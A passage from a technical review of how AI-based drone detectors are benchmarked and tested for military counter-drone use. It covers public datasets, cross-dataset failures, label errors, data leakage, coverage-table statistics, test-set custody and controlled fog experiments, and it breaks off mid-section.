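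The organisers cut long test videos to one minute so that no single recording would dominate the score. That makes sense for a ranking, but it leaves at most 14 minutes of video across the 14 test recordings, too little to support a claim about false alarms per hour. Even if a detector succeeded on all 14, and each counted as an independent trial, the result would only support a success rate of at least about 81% at 95% confidence.

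The neural-network conference IJCNN hosted the 2025 round. In its call for entries, it named confusion with birds as a main difficulty and asked for methods that work at long range and with weak contrast. Some entries rely on methods that a crew could not use in the same way in live operation. *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* describes one such entry, which finished in the top three. The entry fills gaps by interpolating between detections, which a live system could do only after waiting for the later detection. It also runs the detector five times per frame, once on the whole picture and once on each of four overlapping parts, and average precision does not measure the extra computing time.

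The runner-up in the previous round estimated how many drones each video contained and kept only that many bounding boxes per frame. Over a depot, however, there are nearly always no drones, and the army bought the detector to detect them when they do appear.

### The main public datasets

The table compares the datasets that appear most often. Percentages are shares of the infrared bounding boxes, calculated from counts in *CST Anti-UAV*, and lengths are the diagonals of those boxes.

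| Dataset | Sensor | Size | Camera position | Drones in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-vs-Bird (2020) | Visible light | 77 training and 14 test videos | Many fixed, some moving | Most smaller than 32 × 32 pixels |
| Anti-UAV | Visible light and infrared | 318 videos | Rotating mount on the ground | 68% over 50 pixels, 0.3% up to 10 |
| Anti-UAV410 | Infrared | 410 videos | Includes the Anti-UAV infrared videos | 45% over 50 pixels, 4% up to 10 |
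| CST Anti-UAV | Infrared | 220 videos | Rotating mounts and drones | 0.3% over 50 pixels, 32% up to 10 |
| LRDDv3 | Visible light (4K) and infrared | 102,532 visible-light and 29,630 infrared images | Flying drone | Smallest boxes cover 12 pixels in all |

The 2020 release of the Anti-UAV videos includes only four drone models, all made by the Chinese company DJI, and only a few kinds of scene, according to Coluccia and colleagues. The series has since grown, and Ding and colleagues report that the fourth Anti-UAV challenge added a track in which the software has to follow several drones at once.

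CST Anti-UAV (CST) has smaller drones and busier backgrounds, with moving pedestrians and vehicles. Labelling took more than 2,000 hours, and every box was drawn by hand. Each frame is also marked for six conditions, such as whether something hides the drone, so a tester can score performance under each condition separately.

*LRDDv3* (Peterson, Mayers and colleagues, 2026) offers the view closest to an interceptor's, because one drone films another in flight. The team recorded it on 17 days over eight months and calculated the distance between the drones from their GPS and altitude logs. The distances reach 200 m, but most are under 50 m. The target is always a DJI Mini 3, a small commercial drone. The team discarded clips in which the target was out of frame for periods of time, which saved labelling effort, but a tester would need that kind of footage to estimate false alarms over empty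 sky.

### A near-perfect score in 2021

In 2021, Isaac-Medina and colleagues compared four detectors on three datasets: Drone-vs-Bird, MAV-VID (64 videos that each show a single drone) and an early release of Anti-UAV (100 videos). YOLOv3, a member of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of fast detectors, achieved the best result, a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.986 on the visible-light videos of Anti-UAV.

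The other results in the same study suggest that the footage explains most of that score. All four detectors scored between 0.978 and 0.986 on the visible-light Anti-UAV videos, a spread of 0.008. On Drone-vs-Bird, YOLOv3 scored 0.546, the lowest of the four and 0.44 below its score on the Anti-UAV videos.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues point out that the Anti-UAV videos were the most uniform of the three sets, with six drone models in similar settings. The drones were large, averaging 125 by 59 pixels. On the few small drones, YOLOv3 scored 0.143 averaged over the stricter overlap thresholds, against 0.702 on large ones. They used the same validation videos to choose the best version of each detector and to report its score, which tends to inflate the result.

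The paper then tested detectors on a type of sensor they had not seen in training. Faster R-CNN scored 0.828 on visible light after training on infrared video, and 0.644 in the reverse test. The paper suggests that the network had learned the drone's shape more than its colour. But the infrared and visible-light data both came from Anti-UAV and showed the same drone models, so the results are little evidence of how the detector would perform in a new place or on an unfamiliar airframe.

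Results on later datasets suggest that the 0.986 reflected easy footage. CST retrained 20 trackers on Anti-UAV410 and then on its own videos. GlobalTrack, which searches the whole frame for the drone, had a state accuracy of 66.4% when trained and tested on Anti-UAV410. The same trained version fell to 31.0% on the CST test videos. Retraining on CST raised it to 35.9%, the best result of any tracker on those videos. Retraining recovered only 5 of the 35 points lost, so most of the drop came from the difficulty of the new videos.

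Peterson and colleagues instead varied the training data. They trained one YOLO11 model on each of four sources and tested all four on Det-Fly, a set of 13,300 images that drones took of other drones. The model trained on LRDDv3 did best, with an mAP of 0.485 at an overlap threshold of 0.5, and they cite 0.966 for a different model on Det-Fly. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because the models differ and Peterson's detector shrank the 4K pictures to 640 pixels across, which turns a 12-pixel drone into a 2-pixel one. On LRDDv3's own test images, increasing the input size from 640 to 1,920 pixels raised the score from 0.543 to 0.822.

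The LRDDv3 paper concludes that its dataset is diverse enough for models trained on it to generalise well. The Det-Fly result supports this only weakly, because the model trained on Drone-vs-Bird scored 0.484 and did slightly better than the LRDDv3-trained model on a measure that combines precision and recall at one threshold.

### Thermal detectors on unfamiliar footage

The most thorough test across datasets is the thermal study by Lenhard and colleagues, who work mainly at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They chose CST, LRDDv3 and Hamburg2, three datasets from long-wave infrared cameras, which record mainly the heat that objects give off. Hamburg2 contains 66,438 images from two ground-based thermal cameras that filmed the same flights. Its training images show a harbour, and its test images show a university campus.

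Five versions of the detector YOLOv8l were trained from scratch, one on each of the three complete datasets and one on the images from each of the two Hamburg2 cameras. Each version was then run on all five matching test sets. The table gives the mAP for the three complete datasets at the lenient overlap threshold of 0.25.

| Trained on | Training frames | Tested on CST | Tested on Hamburg2 | Tested on LRDDv3 |
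|---|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 124,301 | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.010 |
| Hamburg2 | 49,741 | 0.291 | 0.685 | 0.002 |
| LRDDv3 | 18,460 | 0.426 | 0.746 | 0.418 |

Detectors trained on other footage almost completely failed on LRDDv3, with a mean score of 0.027. On CST the mean was 0.281. Each mean covers four training sources, but three of the four are Hamburg2 or one of its cameras. Counting Hamburg2 only once changes the means to 0.006 on LRDDv3 and 0.36 on CST. On the CST test videos, 3% of detections were false for the detector trained on CST, compared with up to 76% for detectors trained on other footage.

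Transfer also worked much better in one direction than in the other. A detector trained on LRDDv3 scored 0.746 on Hamburg2, but one trained on Hamburg2 scored 0.002 on LRDDv3. Part of the reason may be that LRDDv3 displays heat in artificial colours, while the other two sets are grey. Camera positions and scenes also differ, so Lenhard and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause.

The two Hamburg2 cameras allow a closer comparison. A detector trained on the sharper camera and tested on the other scored 0.614, close to the 0.625 scored by the other camera's own detector. A detector trained on the less sharp camera and tested on the sharper one scored 0.459, against 0.690 for the sharper camera's own detector. The cameras had different viewpoints and fields of view, so even this comparison is not fully matched. It still suggests that a detector an army tests with one thermal camera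 may perform worse with another it buys later.

### Training data and model size

Lenhard and colleagues also trained four sizes of YOLOv8 and three of the newer YOLO11 on CST. These seven models had between 3.2 million and 43.7 million parameters, and their scores on the CST test videos ranged from 0.648 to 0.759. Changing the training data for YOLOv8l raised its score on the same videos from 0.131 to 0.747.

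Larger models often scored little better than smaller ones. The small YOLO11 model scored 0.742 and the large YOLOv8 model 0.747, although the small one had 22% of the parameters and needed 13% of the computation. This matters for an interceptor, which has to carry its computer and battery. The smallest YOLOv8 model scored slightly higher than the next size up.

The paper concludes from these ranges that training data matters more than the choice of model. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the seven models are close relatives, while the training sources differ in camera, viewpoint and scenery. A very different kind of detector might have widened the range across models. Still, a team choosing within the YOLO family would probably gain more from suitable footage than from a larger model. The suitability of footage doesn't depend only on its quantity, since LRDDv3 had the fewest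 training frames of the three datasets, yet the detector trained on it did better on CST than the one trained on Hamburg2.

### Where the detectors miss

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, all seven models missed more than 40% of the drones in the CST test frames. YOLOv8s missed the fewest, 41.9%, but 36.7% of its detections were false. The large YOLO11 model, which had the best mAP, missed 47.1%, and 4.7% of its detections were false.

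These rates are also per frame. The misses clustered in certain parts of the picture, so a drone could stay undetected for as long as it flew there, whereas misses scattered at random would delay an alarm only briefly. The table gives YOLOv8l's miss rates.

| Condition in the CST test frames | Drones missed |
|---|---|
| Water behind the drone | 12% |
| Sky | 22% |
| Mountains | 51% |
| Jungle | 58% |
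| Buildings | 64% |
| Urban areas | 68% |
| Box smaller than 8 × 8 pixels in area | 71% |
| 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 pixels | 45% |
| 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 pixels | 34% |
| 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 pixels | 69% |
| No thermal crossover | 38% |
| Thermal crossover | 65% |

YOLO probably detects the smallest drones less well because it summarises the picture on grids. Each cell of the finest grid covers 8 by 8 pixels, so a drone smaller than that fills only part of one cell. For the depot's thermal camera, with 640 pixels across 10 degrees, a half-metre drone becomes narrower than 8 pixels beyond about 230 m. At 30 metres per second, the drone covers that distance in under eight seconds.

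The detector missed some of the drones that appear largest in the image for a different reason. Such drones make up at most 1% of the boxes in CST, so it had seen hardly any in training. During terminal guidance, the target grows in the image as the interceptor closes in, so a detector trained only on distant drones could work at handover but fail in the last second.

Thermal crossover occurs when a drone and its background have similar temperatures, which removes the contrast a thermal camera depends on. It affected more than half the drones in CST, and all seven models missed far more drones when it occurred.

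Buildings were behind the drone in 43% of the training frames, so a lack of building footage does not explain the poor result against buildings. The detector also mistook passing aircraft for drones in these scenes. The effects of crossover and background are hard to separate because the frames marked for crossover cluster along a building's facade. The models also missed drones in front of the facade in frames not marked for crossover. The facade's structure may hide the drones, or the yes-or-no label may be too coarse to record weak contrast.

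### Pictures, text and boxes that distort the score

A thermal sensor records 12 to 16 bits per pixel, which the camera compresses into the 8 bits, or 256 brightness levels, of ordinary video. Many cameras adjust this conversion from frame to frame, so the same drone can look bright in one frame and dull in the next because something hot has entered the picture. Some cameras also sharpen edges or boost local contrast. Dataset publishers seldom document these steps, so a unit often cannot tell whether a benchmark resembles its own camera's images. Lenhard and colleagues reviewed nine infrared datasets and, for four of them, had to infer even the infrared band from the pictures.

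Several datasets have the time, the camera's heading or a crosshair burned into the picture, and these overlays can confuse a detector. In CST, the detector sometimes reported isolated characters as drones, and where a character covered part of a drone, the predicted box shifted towards the text. This may be shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to the object. If drones often appear beside the crosshair because the operator keeps them there, the crosshair becomes such a cue. The detector could then score well on test videos from the same camera but lose the cue on a camera that adds no overlay.

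The datasets follow different conventions for bounding boxes. CST's annotators drew them tightly around the drone's body, Hamburg2's included the arms and blurred propellers, and LRDDv3's drew them looser still. These differences affect the scores on Hamburg2. At an overlap threshold of 0.25, the detector trained on LRDDv3 scored highest at 0.746, followed by the CST detector at 0.732 and Hamburg2's own at 0.685. Averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the order reversed, with Hamburg2's own detector at 0.495, CST at 0.416 and LRDDv3 at 0.358. Part of the Hamburg2 detector's advantage at strict thresholds is that it learned how Hamburg2's annotators draw boxes.

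Some labels are wrong. The 2025 Drone-vs-Bird entrants investigated poor results and found two videos in which the boxes were out of sync with the frames, possibly because someone had deleted frames at the start. Correct detections in those videos could therefore count as errors. They published corrected labels.

In LRDDv3, a script converted the boxes from the visible-light images to fit the thermal ones, and people then reviewed the results. Lenhard and colleagues still found occasional boxes with little or no overlap with the drone. This may partly explain why even the detector trained on LRDDv3 reached only 0.418 when tested on the same dataset.

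Peterson and colleagues also had a YOLO11 model propose boxes for the visible-light images, and people then corrected the boxes. This is efficient, but if both the model and the reviewers overlooked a faint drone, the ground truth has no box for it. A better detector that finds the drone is then marked as making a false detection, and a detector similar to YOLO11 is not penalised for missing it.

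### Familiar scenes in the test set

Data leakage occurs when information from the test material reaches a model during its development. The simplest case is splitting a video frame by frame. If a developer puts every fifth frame of a 25-frame-per-second video into the test set and trains on the rest, each test frame has a nearly identical training frame 40 milliseconds away. The model can then score well by remembering the scene. Peterson and colleagues kept only five frames a second to reduce this repetition. Sampling alone does not remove the repetition, so developers also have to keep each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set.

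Separate recordings can still share a location. Some places in the 2020 Drone-vs-Bird test videos also appear in the training videos, so a model may have learned their rooftops and trees. Separate scores for familiar and new places would show how much this familiarity helped. CST's training and validation sets contain different clips from the same sequences, although its test sequences are separate. Hamburg2 is split more strictly, between harbour and campus, so its results come closer to what a unit needs to know before it moves to a new site.

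Datasets also share footage. Anti-UAV410 contains infrared videos from the older Anti-UAV set, so a team that trains on Anti-UAV410 and reports a score on Anti-UAV may be testing on footage it trained on.

The 2025 entrants introduced a subtler leak by swapping videos between their training and validation sets after seeing how their model performed. They wanted a varied validation set, and the process helped them find the label errors, but their validation score was no longer independent of the model. The score on the organisers' unseen test videos did not have this problem.

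### What a ranking settles

When two detectors process the same frames, clearer weather or a larger drone cannot explain a difference in their scores. If the difference is larger than the statistical uncertainty, it comes from the detectors and their training. Benchmarks support this conclusion better than any other, but only for the footage and metric used. Isaac-Medina and colleagues reported results for four detectors on five collections, counting visible-light, infrared and combined Anti-UAV videos separately, and each detector came first on at least one collection.

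SiamDT and GlobalTrack led on both Anti-UAV410 and CST, so rankings are not arbitrary. Both trackers search the whole frame, which helps them find a drone that has left the picture and returned. The order of the other trackers changed between datasets. OSTrack with a larger search region beat OSTrack with a smaller one by five points on Anti-UAV410 but lost to it by one point on CST. Evaluators can place some trust in a large lead that recurs on different footage, but very little in a small lead on one dataset.

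A commander cannot predict from the score how the detector will perform at the depot, because YOLOv8l's overall miss rate of 54% on CST depends on how often each background occurs in the dataset. If 80% of the drones at a site appeared against open sky and 20% against urban areas, the miss rates in the table would give an overall rate of 31%, or 59% with the proportions reversed. Even this adjustment assumes that the site's camera, drones and buildings resemble those in CST, which the tests across datasets give little reason to expect.

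Benchmarks are still worth keeping because they let a team compare dozens of models in a few days without an airfield, and repeat the comparison after every software change to check whether anything has become worse. Outsiders can also inspect the footage, which let the 2025 entrants correct the labels of a contest they had entered. Tests on public recordings also revealed the weaknesses with small drones, buildings and thermal crossover before anyone had to discover them against a real drone.

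A poor benchmark score is often more useful than a good one. If a detector misses most drones in front of buildings in a public dataset, a unit guarding a town has reason to reject it, or at least to find out why it misses them, before paying for test flights. Even if the detector does well, the unit still needs to test it on recordings from its own cameras, showing the drones and backgrounds it expects to face.

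## Reference datasets and checklists for a specific mission

Before the unit at the depot can test a detector on recordings from its own camera, someone has to decide what to film, how to grade the difficulty of each target, and what score is good enough. Arnaudov and colleagues propose a framework for making these decisions for high-risk counter-drone models that work on visible-light or infrared images. They work for Resaro, which sells AI testing, so they stand to gain if armies adopt the framework.

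The framework starts with a reference dataset, a controlled and documented set of images that nobody uses for training. The framework also includes criteria for building the dataset and measuring its properties, and a way to identify the hardest targets to detect. Testers compare models on this dataset under the same rules, look for conditions in which each model performs poorly, and complete a checklist before deployment. Decision-makers then apply go/no-go criteria, thresholds fixed before the tests. Arnaudov and colleagues argue that whoever chooses a counter-drone system has to understand in advance when it may perform poorly or fail.

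Applied to the depot, with invented numbers, the steps might look as follows.

### Specifying the recordings

Arnaudov and colleagues want to connect governance, operational and technical requirements. At the depot, the commander decides how many missed drones and false alarms are tolerable, the crew states how many seconds it needs, and engineers turn both into a distance and a success rate. All three must agree on the operational design domain, because it determines what to film.

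For each recording, the team notes the drone model, distance, background, weather, site, camera and camera settings. Without these notes, nobody can find out later whether, for example, most failures happened in rain. The distance has to come from flight logs, as it did for Peterson and colleagues. To measure false alarms, the team also needs many hours of footage that shows birds and aircraft but no drones.

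A dataset's distances in metres are of little use without details of the lens, which also affects how many pixels a drone spans. Ojdanić, Paternoster and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the required optical resolution for deep learning-based long-range UAV detection*, built a test set of a small drone filmed against clear and complex backgrounds at distances from 500 to 2,500 m. They used a telescope with a focal length of 1,325 mm. If the sensor's pixels were 0.005 mm wide, a half-metre drone at 2,500 m would span 53 pixels, compared with two in the depot's camera.

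It also helps to record the distance at which the detector first found the drone, not only whether it met the 450 m requirement. If the crew turns out to need 20 seconds instead of 15, the team can then rescore the recordings at 600 m without flying again, except those in which the drone came into view too late to be detected at that distance.

### Sixteen cells

A coverage table sorts recordings by condition. The table below divides the 200 approaches on which the depot's detector scored 97%, using two values each for target type, range, background and weather. Range here means the distance at which the drone first comes into view, for instance from behind a hill. Each entry gives the number of drones the detector found by 450 m, out of the number of approaches.

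| Target and range | Sky, clear | Sky, light rain | Forest edge, clear | Forest edge, light rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, 600–800 m | 48 of 48 | 16 of 16 | 20 of 20 | 6 of 6 |
| Quadcopter, 450–600 m | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 12 of 13 | 3 of 7 |
| Fixed-wing, 600–800 m | 20 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
| Fixed-wing, 450–600 m | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | none |

The detector found 97% of the drones overall. It found all 145 that flew against the sky, but only 49 of the 55 that flew against trees. It missed more than half of the quadcopters that appeared late, in rain, in front of the forest edge. Nobody had recorded a fixed-wing drone in those conditions. A commander who sees only the average would not know about the missed quadcopters or the gap in the data.

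Even cells with no failures are weaker evidence than they seem. At 95% confidence, one success out of one shows only that the success rate is at least 5%. The fullest cell, with 48 successes out of 48, shows only that the rate is at least 94% at the same confidence level, so no single cell shows that the detector meets the 95% requirement.

A team needs 59 approaches without a failure to support a 95% rate in one cell. The next table assumes that each approach takes ten minutes to fly.

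| Values per condition | Cells | Approaches needed | Eight-hour days of flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 944 | 20 |
| 3 | 81 | 4,779 | 100 |
| 4 | 256 | 15,104 | 315 |

Adding day and night as a fifth condition would double every row. The US Department of Defense (2025) says in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include the large number of parameters, models' sensitivity to small changes in input, and how quickly developers change configurations.

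### Choosing which cells to fill

In June 2019, the NATO measurement campaign *SET-260* spent six days recording the visible and infrared signatures of drones in a replica of a European village. Because time was short, the team filmed only in the village centre and the industrial zone, by day and by night, and left out the residential neighbourhood and the modern zone. It chose these two areas because it judged crowds and chemical stores to be the most likely targets of a terrorist drone attack.

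A team that makes such a choice should record what it left out. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), an annex by a working group, asks developers to document how they divided the endless possible tests into scenarios, justify their choice of critical and borderline scenarios, and analyse the risks of the scenarios they do not test.

The annex also describes a way to reduce the number of scenarios. Experts list the factors that make a situation critical, propose a cause for each, check it against data, and group scenarios that share a cause. If the depot's detector fails in rain because the drone loses contrast, haze should have the same effect, and one "low contrast" cell could replace separate cells for rain and haze. But if the real cause is water on the lens, testing in haze would not show how the detector performs in rain, so the case for merging the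 cells depends on the evidence for the cause.

Statistical design can also reduce the number of approaches needed. With three values for each of four conditions, nine well-chosen cells out of 81 include every pair of values from different conditions at least once, such as every background with every kind of weather. At 59 approaches per cell, that requires 531 approaches instead of 4,779. However, the nine cells include only a third of the possible combinations of values for three conditions. The depot's detector did well with any two of late appearance, trees and rain but failed when all three occurred together, so this design could easily have missed the problem.

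At the depot, the next test flights are best used for the cell with three hits out of seven, then for the empty one. Tests of quadcopters against a clear sky can wait, even if that condition is the most common. Past frequency is a poor guide to what to test next, because an enemy who notices that drones get through along the forest edge in rain will send more of them that way.

### Grading hard targets

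Size alone does not determine how hard a drone is to detect. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Edge of Visibility* explains that once a drone fills only a few pixels, detection depends mainly on how far its signal stands out from the noise. A simple measure is

contrast ratio = (brightness of drone − average brightness of background) ÷ standard deviation of background

Suppose a drone has a brightness of 132 and the sky behind it averages 120 with a standard deviation of 4. The ratio of the brightness difference to the standard deviation is 12/4 = 3. In front of a treeline with the same average but a standard deviation of 15, the ratio falls to 0.8, although the drone is the same size. Larger drones are still easier to detect, because averaging over *n* pixels raises the ratio by a factor of √*n* if the noise in each pixel is independent. The factor is 2 for a drone that covers 2 by 2 pixels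 and 7 for one that covers 7 by 7. The gain is smaller against trees, because branches and leaves form patterns that extend over many pixels.

A tester could grade a target as hard if it is narrower than 8 pixels, has a contrast ratio below 2 or is partly hidden, and as easy if it is wider than 16 pixels, has a contrast ratio above 5 and is in full view. All other targets would be medium. To check the scheme, the tester runs several unrelated detectors. If they do not find a smaller share of the drones as the grade gets harder, the limits need to change.

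Difficulty grades should describe the picture, not whether the current model misses the target. Grading by the current model's misses would distort the comparison with any new model. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 30 of 100 drones, and 20 of the misses are the same. If the tester labels A's 30 misses as the hard set, A finds none of them and B finds ten. B appears to be better at hard targets, although the two are equally good. Grades based on the picture can also expose weaknesses peculiar to one model, such as the thermal detector's failure to find most of the largest drones because its training data contained so few.

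### Checking the dataset itself

Errors in a reference dataset affect the score of every model tested on it. The European Defence Agency's annex describes the safeAI-kit, a tool from the defence consultancy IABG for finding such errors. The tool's dataset analysis covers consistency, completeness, representativeness, balance, bias and accuracy.

The team can calculate several of these properties for the depot. Fifteen of the 16 cells contain recordings, so completeness is 94%. Balance is poor, with 48 approaches in one cell and none in another. To judge representativeness, the team compares the dataset with the mission. If the team expects 60% of drones to appear in front of trees, the dataset is too easy, because only 27.5% of its approaches do. Weighting the results to match the mission lowers the detector's score from 97% to about 93%, below the requirement. To estimate label accuracy,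 a second person can redraw the boxes on a sample of frames without seeing the originals.

The annex gives no results from using the kit, so an army cannot tell from it how many bad datasets the kit would catch.

The working group recommends looking for data errors directly instead of treating a model's performance as a sign of data quality. Entrants found the out-of-sync labels in the Drone-vs-Bird videos because they were investigating poor scores. An error that raises scores, such as a test video that is also in the training set, gives nobody a reason to investigate.

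### Comparing models and applying the checklist

With a shared reference dataset, testers can compare two models approach by approach. Suppose model A finds 194 of the 200 drones and model B finds 190. Both find 188, A alone finds six, B alone finds two, and both miss four. Only the eight approaches on which the models differ help show which is better at finding drones. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time, so the team should choose on other grounds, such as false alarms or speed.

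A pre-deployment checklist turns the remaining questions into items that someone has to sign. For the depot it might include these:

| Check | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Camera | All test recordings come from the camera and lens in service |
| Independence | A search finds no test recording in the supplier's training data |
| Priority cells | At most 4 failures in 200 approaches per cell |
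| False alarms | At most one an hour, over several days at the site |
| Mirrored pictures | The predicted box moves to the mirrored position |
| Delay | Under 0.1 seconds in 99% of frames, on the computer in service |

The mirrored pictures are an example of metamorphic testing, which the European Defence Agency's annex recommends. Testers change an input in a known way and check whether the output changes as it should. They can do this with thousands of pictures without drawing any new boxes. The annex also proposes a "golden data set" on which developers rerun every version of a model to notice quickly when an update makes something worse.

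Requiring every cell to pass 59 approaches without a failure would reject even good detectors. A detector with a true success rate of 99%, well above the requirement, would pass a single cell only 55% of the time and all 16 cells less than once in 10,000 tests. With 200 approaches and up to four failures allowed, the same detector would pass a cell about 95% of the time. Few units can fly that many approaches for every cell, so it makes sense to set firm thresholds for a handful of priority cells and treat poor results elsewhere as a reason to investigate.

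The recommendation can also vary by condition. The depot's detector might get a "go" for drones against the sky and a "no-go" for drones against the forest edge in rain, where the unit would post an observer or add another sensor. The test results then become part of the assurance case, the wider argument that the system is acceptable for its use.

### Who holds the test set

A supplier who holds the test recordings can train on them, or choose the confidence threshold that suits them. The army should therefore keep the recordings itself or give them to a laboratory that does not sell detectors. For a proof of concept, the European Defence Agency's annex suggests using new datasets from the military or an external research partner.

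The supplier can also protect its own secrets. It delivers a finished model, which the custodian runs on pictures the supplier never sees. The safeAI-kit needs only the model's outputs for most of its checks and accepts models in ONNX, an open file format that works with many kinds of software.

If a supplier can take the test repeatedly, it can choose a version of its system that scored well by chance. The custodian should therefore limit the number of attempts and report results for each cell (a combination of conditions such as drone type and background), not for each recording. A supplier might then learn that its system detects quadcopters late in front of wet trees, but it would have to film its own examples to fix the problem.

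*Evaluation of Drone Detection Technologies* describes how a team collected and labelled images to test a drone detector from Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency, scored it in various environments and with distracting objects, then trained new models to correct the shortcomings. This cycle is useful for developers, but a new model cannot be tested fairly on recordings used to guide its retraining. A dataset custodian therefore needs one collection for diagnosis, which suppliers may see, and a sealed one for acceptance.

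Open competitions involve the same trade-off. NCIA's *NATO launches data challenge to counter drone threats* (2026) invites universities, researchers and companies to combine data from several sensors to detect, track, classify and identify small drones. Wide access brings in more ideas, but once entrants have received a recording, nobody can use it for a sealed test.

The custodian must also track versions. The European Defence Agency's working group wants datasets, code and models to have version numbers as early as possible. If a detector scores 97% on version 1 of the dataset and its successor scores 93% on version 2, the successor may be worse or the new recordings may be harder. Running the old detector on version 2 shows which explanation is right. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files, lets the custodian prove that nobody has altered them between two tests.

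### When new drones appear

Cristian Coman, a senior scientist at NATO's communications agency, said in a September 2025 interview that changes appear on the battlefield in Ukraine perhaps every two weeks (NATO, 2025). A new drone type would add eight cells to the depot's table. Filling them at 59 approaches each would take 472 approaches, or about ten days of flying. That is two working weeks, so another change may have appeared by the time the cells are filled.

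Many changes to drones will barely affect how they look on camera. A drone controlled through an optical fibre evades radio monitoring, but at 12 pixels wide it probably looks much like a radio-controlled one. The team should be more concerned about changes in size, shape, heat or speed. As soon as the team hears of such a change, it can add the new drone type to the coverage table with empty cells, so that the commander sees the gap before anyone has filmed the drone.

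The team then runs a quick screening test. If the detector finds the new drone on 29 approaches in a row, which takes about five hours of flying, the result supports a success rate of at least 90% in that day's conditions. If the detector fails early, the team needs more recordings and probably a retrained model. Under the European Defence Agency's scheme, any change to a deployed component sends it back to the integration stage or earlier, where developers test it on the golden dataset again. The older recordings stay in that dataset as long as the enemy flies the older drones, because retraining on a new type can make a model worse at detecting older ones.

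### Whether bespoke testing is too slow

Bespoke testing may be too slow for a war in which drones change every few weeks. Arnaudov and colleagues say that it is resource-intensive, but also that public benchmarks often lack relevance to specific counter-drone missions. They propose making testing routine and automated, and giving allied defence agencies a common frame of reference so that they can share information.

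Reusing recordings in automated tests works well when only the software changes. If the recordings take 20 days to collect and each test run takes an hour, testing the first model takes just over 20 days, and each later model takes an hour. The approach works less well when the drones, the camera or the site change, because automation cannot replace new test flights against the relevant backgrounds and in the relevant weather. Those changes are also the reason for mission-specific testing.

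Sharing recordings could spread the cost of test flights, and there is also demand for common test methods. Janes (2023) quotes Geert De Cubber, a Belgian military robotics researcher, who called manufacturers' claims to detect 90% or 95% of drones "worthless" without a standardised test. The trade site C-UAS Hub reports that JIATF-401, a US interagency task force, has adopted standard guidelines for testing counter-drone equipment. Armies can share methods more easily than recordings, because footage from one thermal camera may be of little use for testing another, and each additional holder makes a leak more likely.

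Bespoke testing is therefore still worthwhile, although the objection is right that it cannot achieve complete coverage. A few days of flying in the cells that worry the commander most would have revealed the depot's problem with wet trees, and no public dataset would have shown it for that camera at that site.

People who do not sell Resaro's framework should test whether it is the best way to organise those days. They could rank ten detectors with the framework and again with a public benchmark, then compare both rankings with results from drone flights at a site that appears in neither dataset. If the framework predicts the field results better, and the detectors fail in the conditions it marked as weak, armies have a reason to pay for it. If the public benchmark predicts the results equally well, armies can spend the money on more flights.

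## Controlled experiments and simulated images

The depot's detector missed four of the seven quadcopters that appeared late, in light rain, in front of the forest edge. Testers cannot tell from these flights how much the rain contributed to the misses, because the light, the wind and the flight path also differed between approaches. A controlled experiment removes those differences. Testers copy recordings made in clear weather, add an artificial disturbance to the copies at several strengths, and run the detector on all of them. The drone stays in the same place in every copy, so the boxes drawn for the clear frames remain correct.

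### One disturbance at ten strengths

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) ran this kind of test on the visible-light videos of Anti-UAV. They trained one YOLOv5m detector on clear images and another, with the same design and settings, on an equal mixture of clear and fogged images. They added artificial fog to the 91 test videos at ten strengths, set by a coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.14. The table gives the mAP, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, for most of these strengths.

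| Fog strength β | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and fogged images |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.06 | 0.278 | 0.482 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.08 | 0.122 | 0.437 |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.365 |
| 0.12 | 0.038 | 0.243 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Most of the drop in performance came from missed drones. The recall of the detector trained on clear images fell from 0.919 to 0.382 at β = 0.07. The boxes that still counted as correct overlapped the true ones about as well as before, although a badly displaced box would not have counted as correct.

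Testing only clear air and the heaviest fog would not have shown the shape of this decline. A straight line between those two results predicts a score of 0.29 at β = 0.07, but the measured score was 0.19. For each 0.01 increase in β, the score fell by about 0.04 between clear air and β = 0.05, and by about 0.09 in each of the next two steps. Levy Birkental and colleagues describe the onset of fog as the steepest drop, since a third of the total loss falls in the first step, but that step is five times as wide as the others. Nobody tested the range between 0 and 0.05, so the detector might cope with light haze or start to fail at once.

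An experiment can easily change two things by accident. The detector shrinks each frame to 640 pixels across, which might explain some of the missed small drones, so the team reran it at 1,280. Recall on small drones at β = 0.07 fell from 0.624 to 0.517. The network had never trained on images of that size, so the rerun changed more than the resolution, and the team calls the result inconclusive.

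### From a curve to an operating limit

The operating limit is the strongest disturbance at which a detector still meets a requirement set before the test. If the requirement were a score of 0.40, the version trained with fog would meet it up to β = 0.09. The other version would fail at β = 0.05, the lowest strength tested, so testers would need to add weaker fog to find its limit.

For the depot, a more useful measure than mAP would be the share of approaches on which the detector finds the drone by 450 m. Suppose the team replays 200 clear-weather approaches at each strength and allows four misses, as in the checklist for priority cells. If the detector misses two drones at the first strength, three at the second, four at the third and eleven at the fourth, the third strength is the limit. The replays require only computing time.

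The team should draw separate curves for drones against the sky and against trees. Most of the approaches in rain were against the sky, so a single curve for rain would have hidden the misses in front of wet trees.

Training with fog raised the limit but lowered the clear-weather score by 9%. The training fog was generated with the same formula, and at the same ten strengths, as the test fog. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to that formula, and only a test in real fog could show how much.

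### Why artificial fog may mislead

The usual formula for artificial fog mixes each pixel with the brightness of the fog, *A*:

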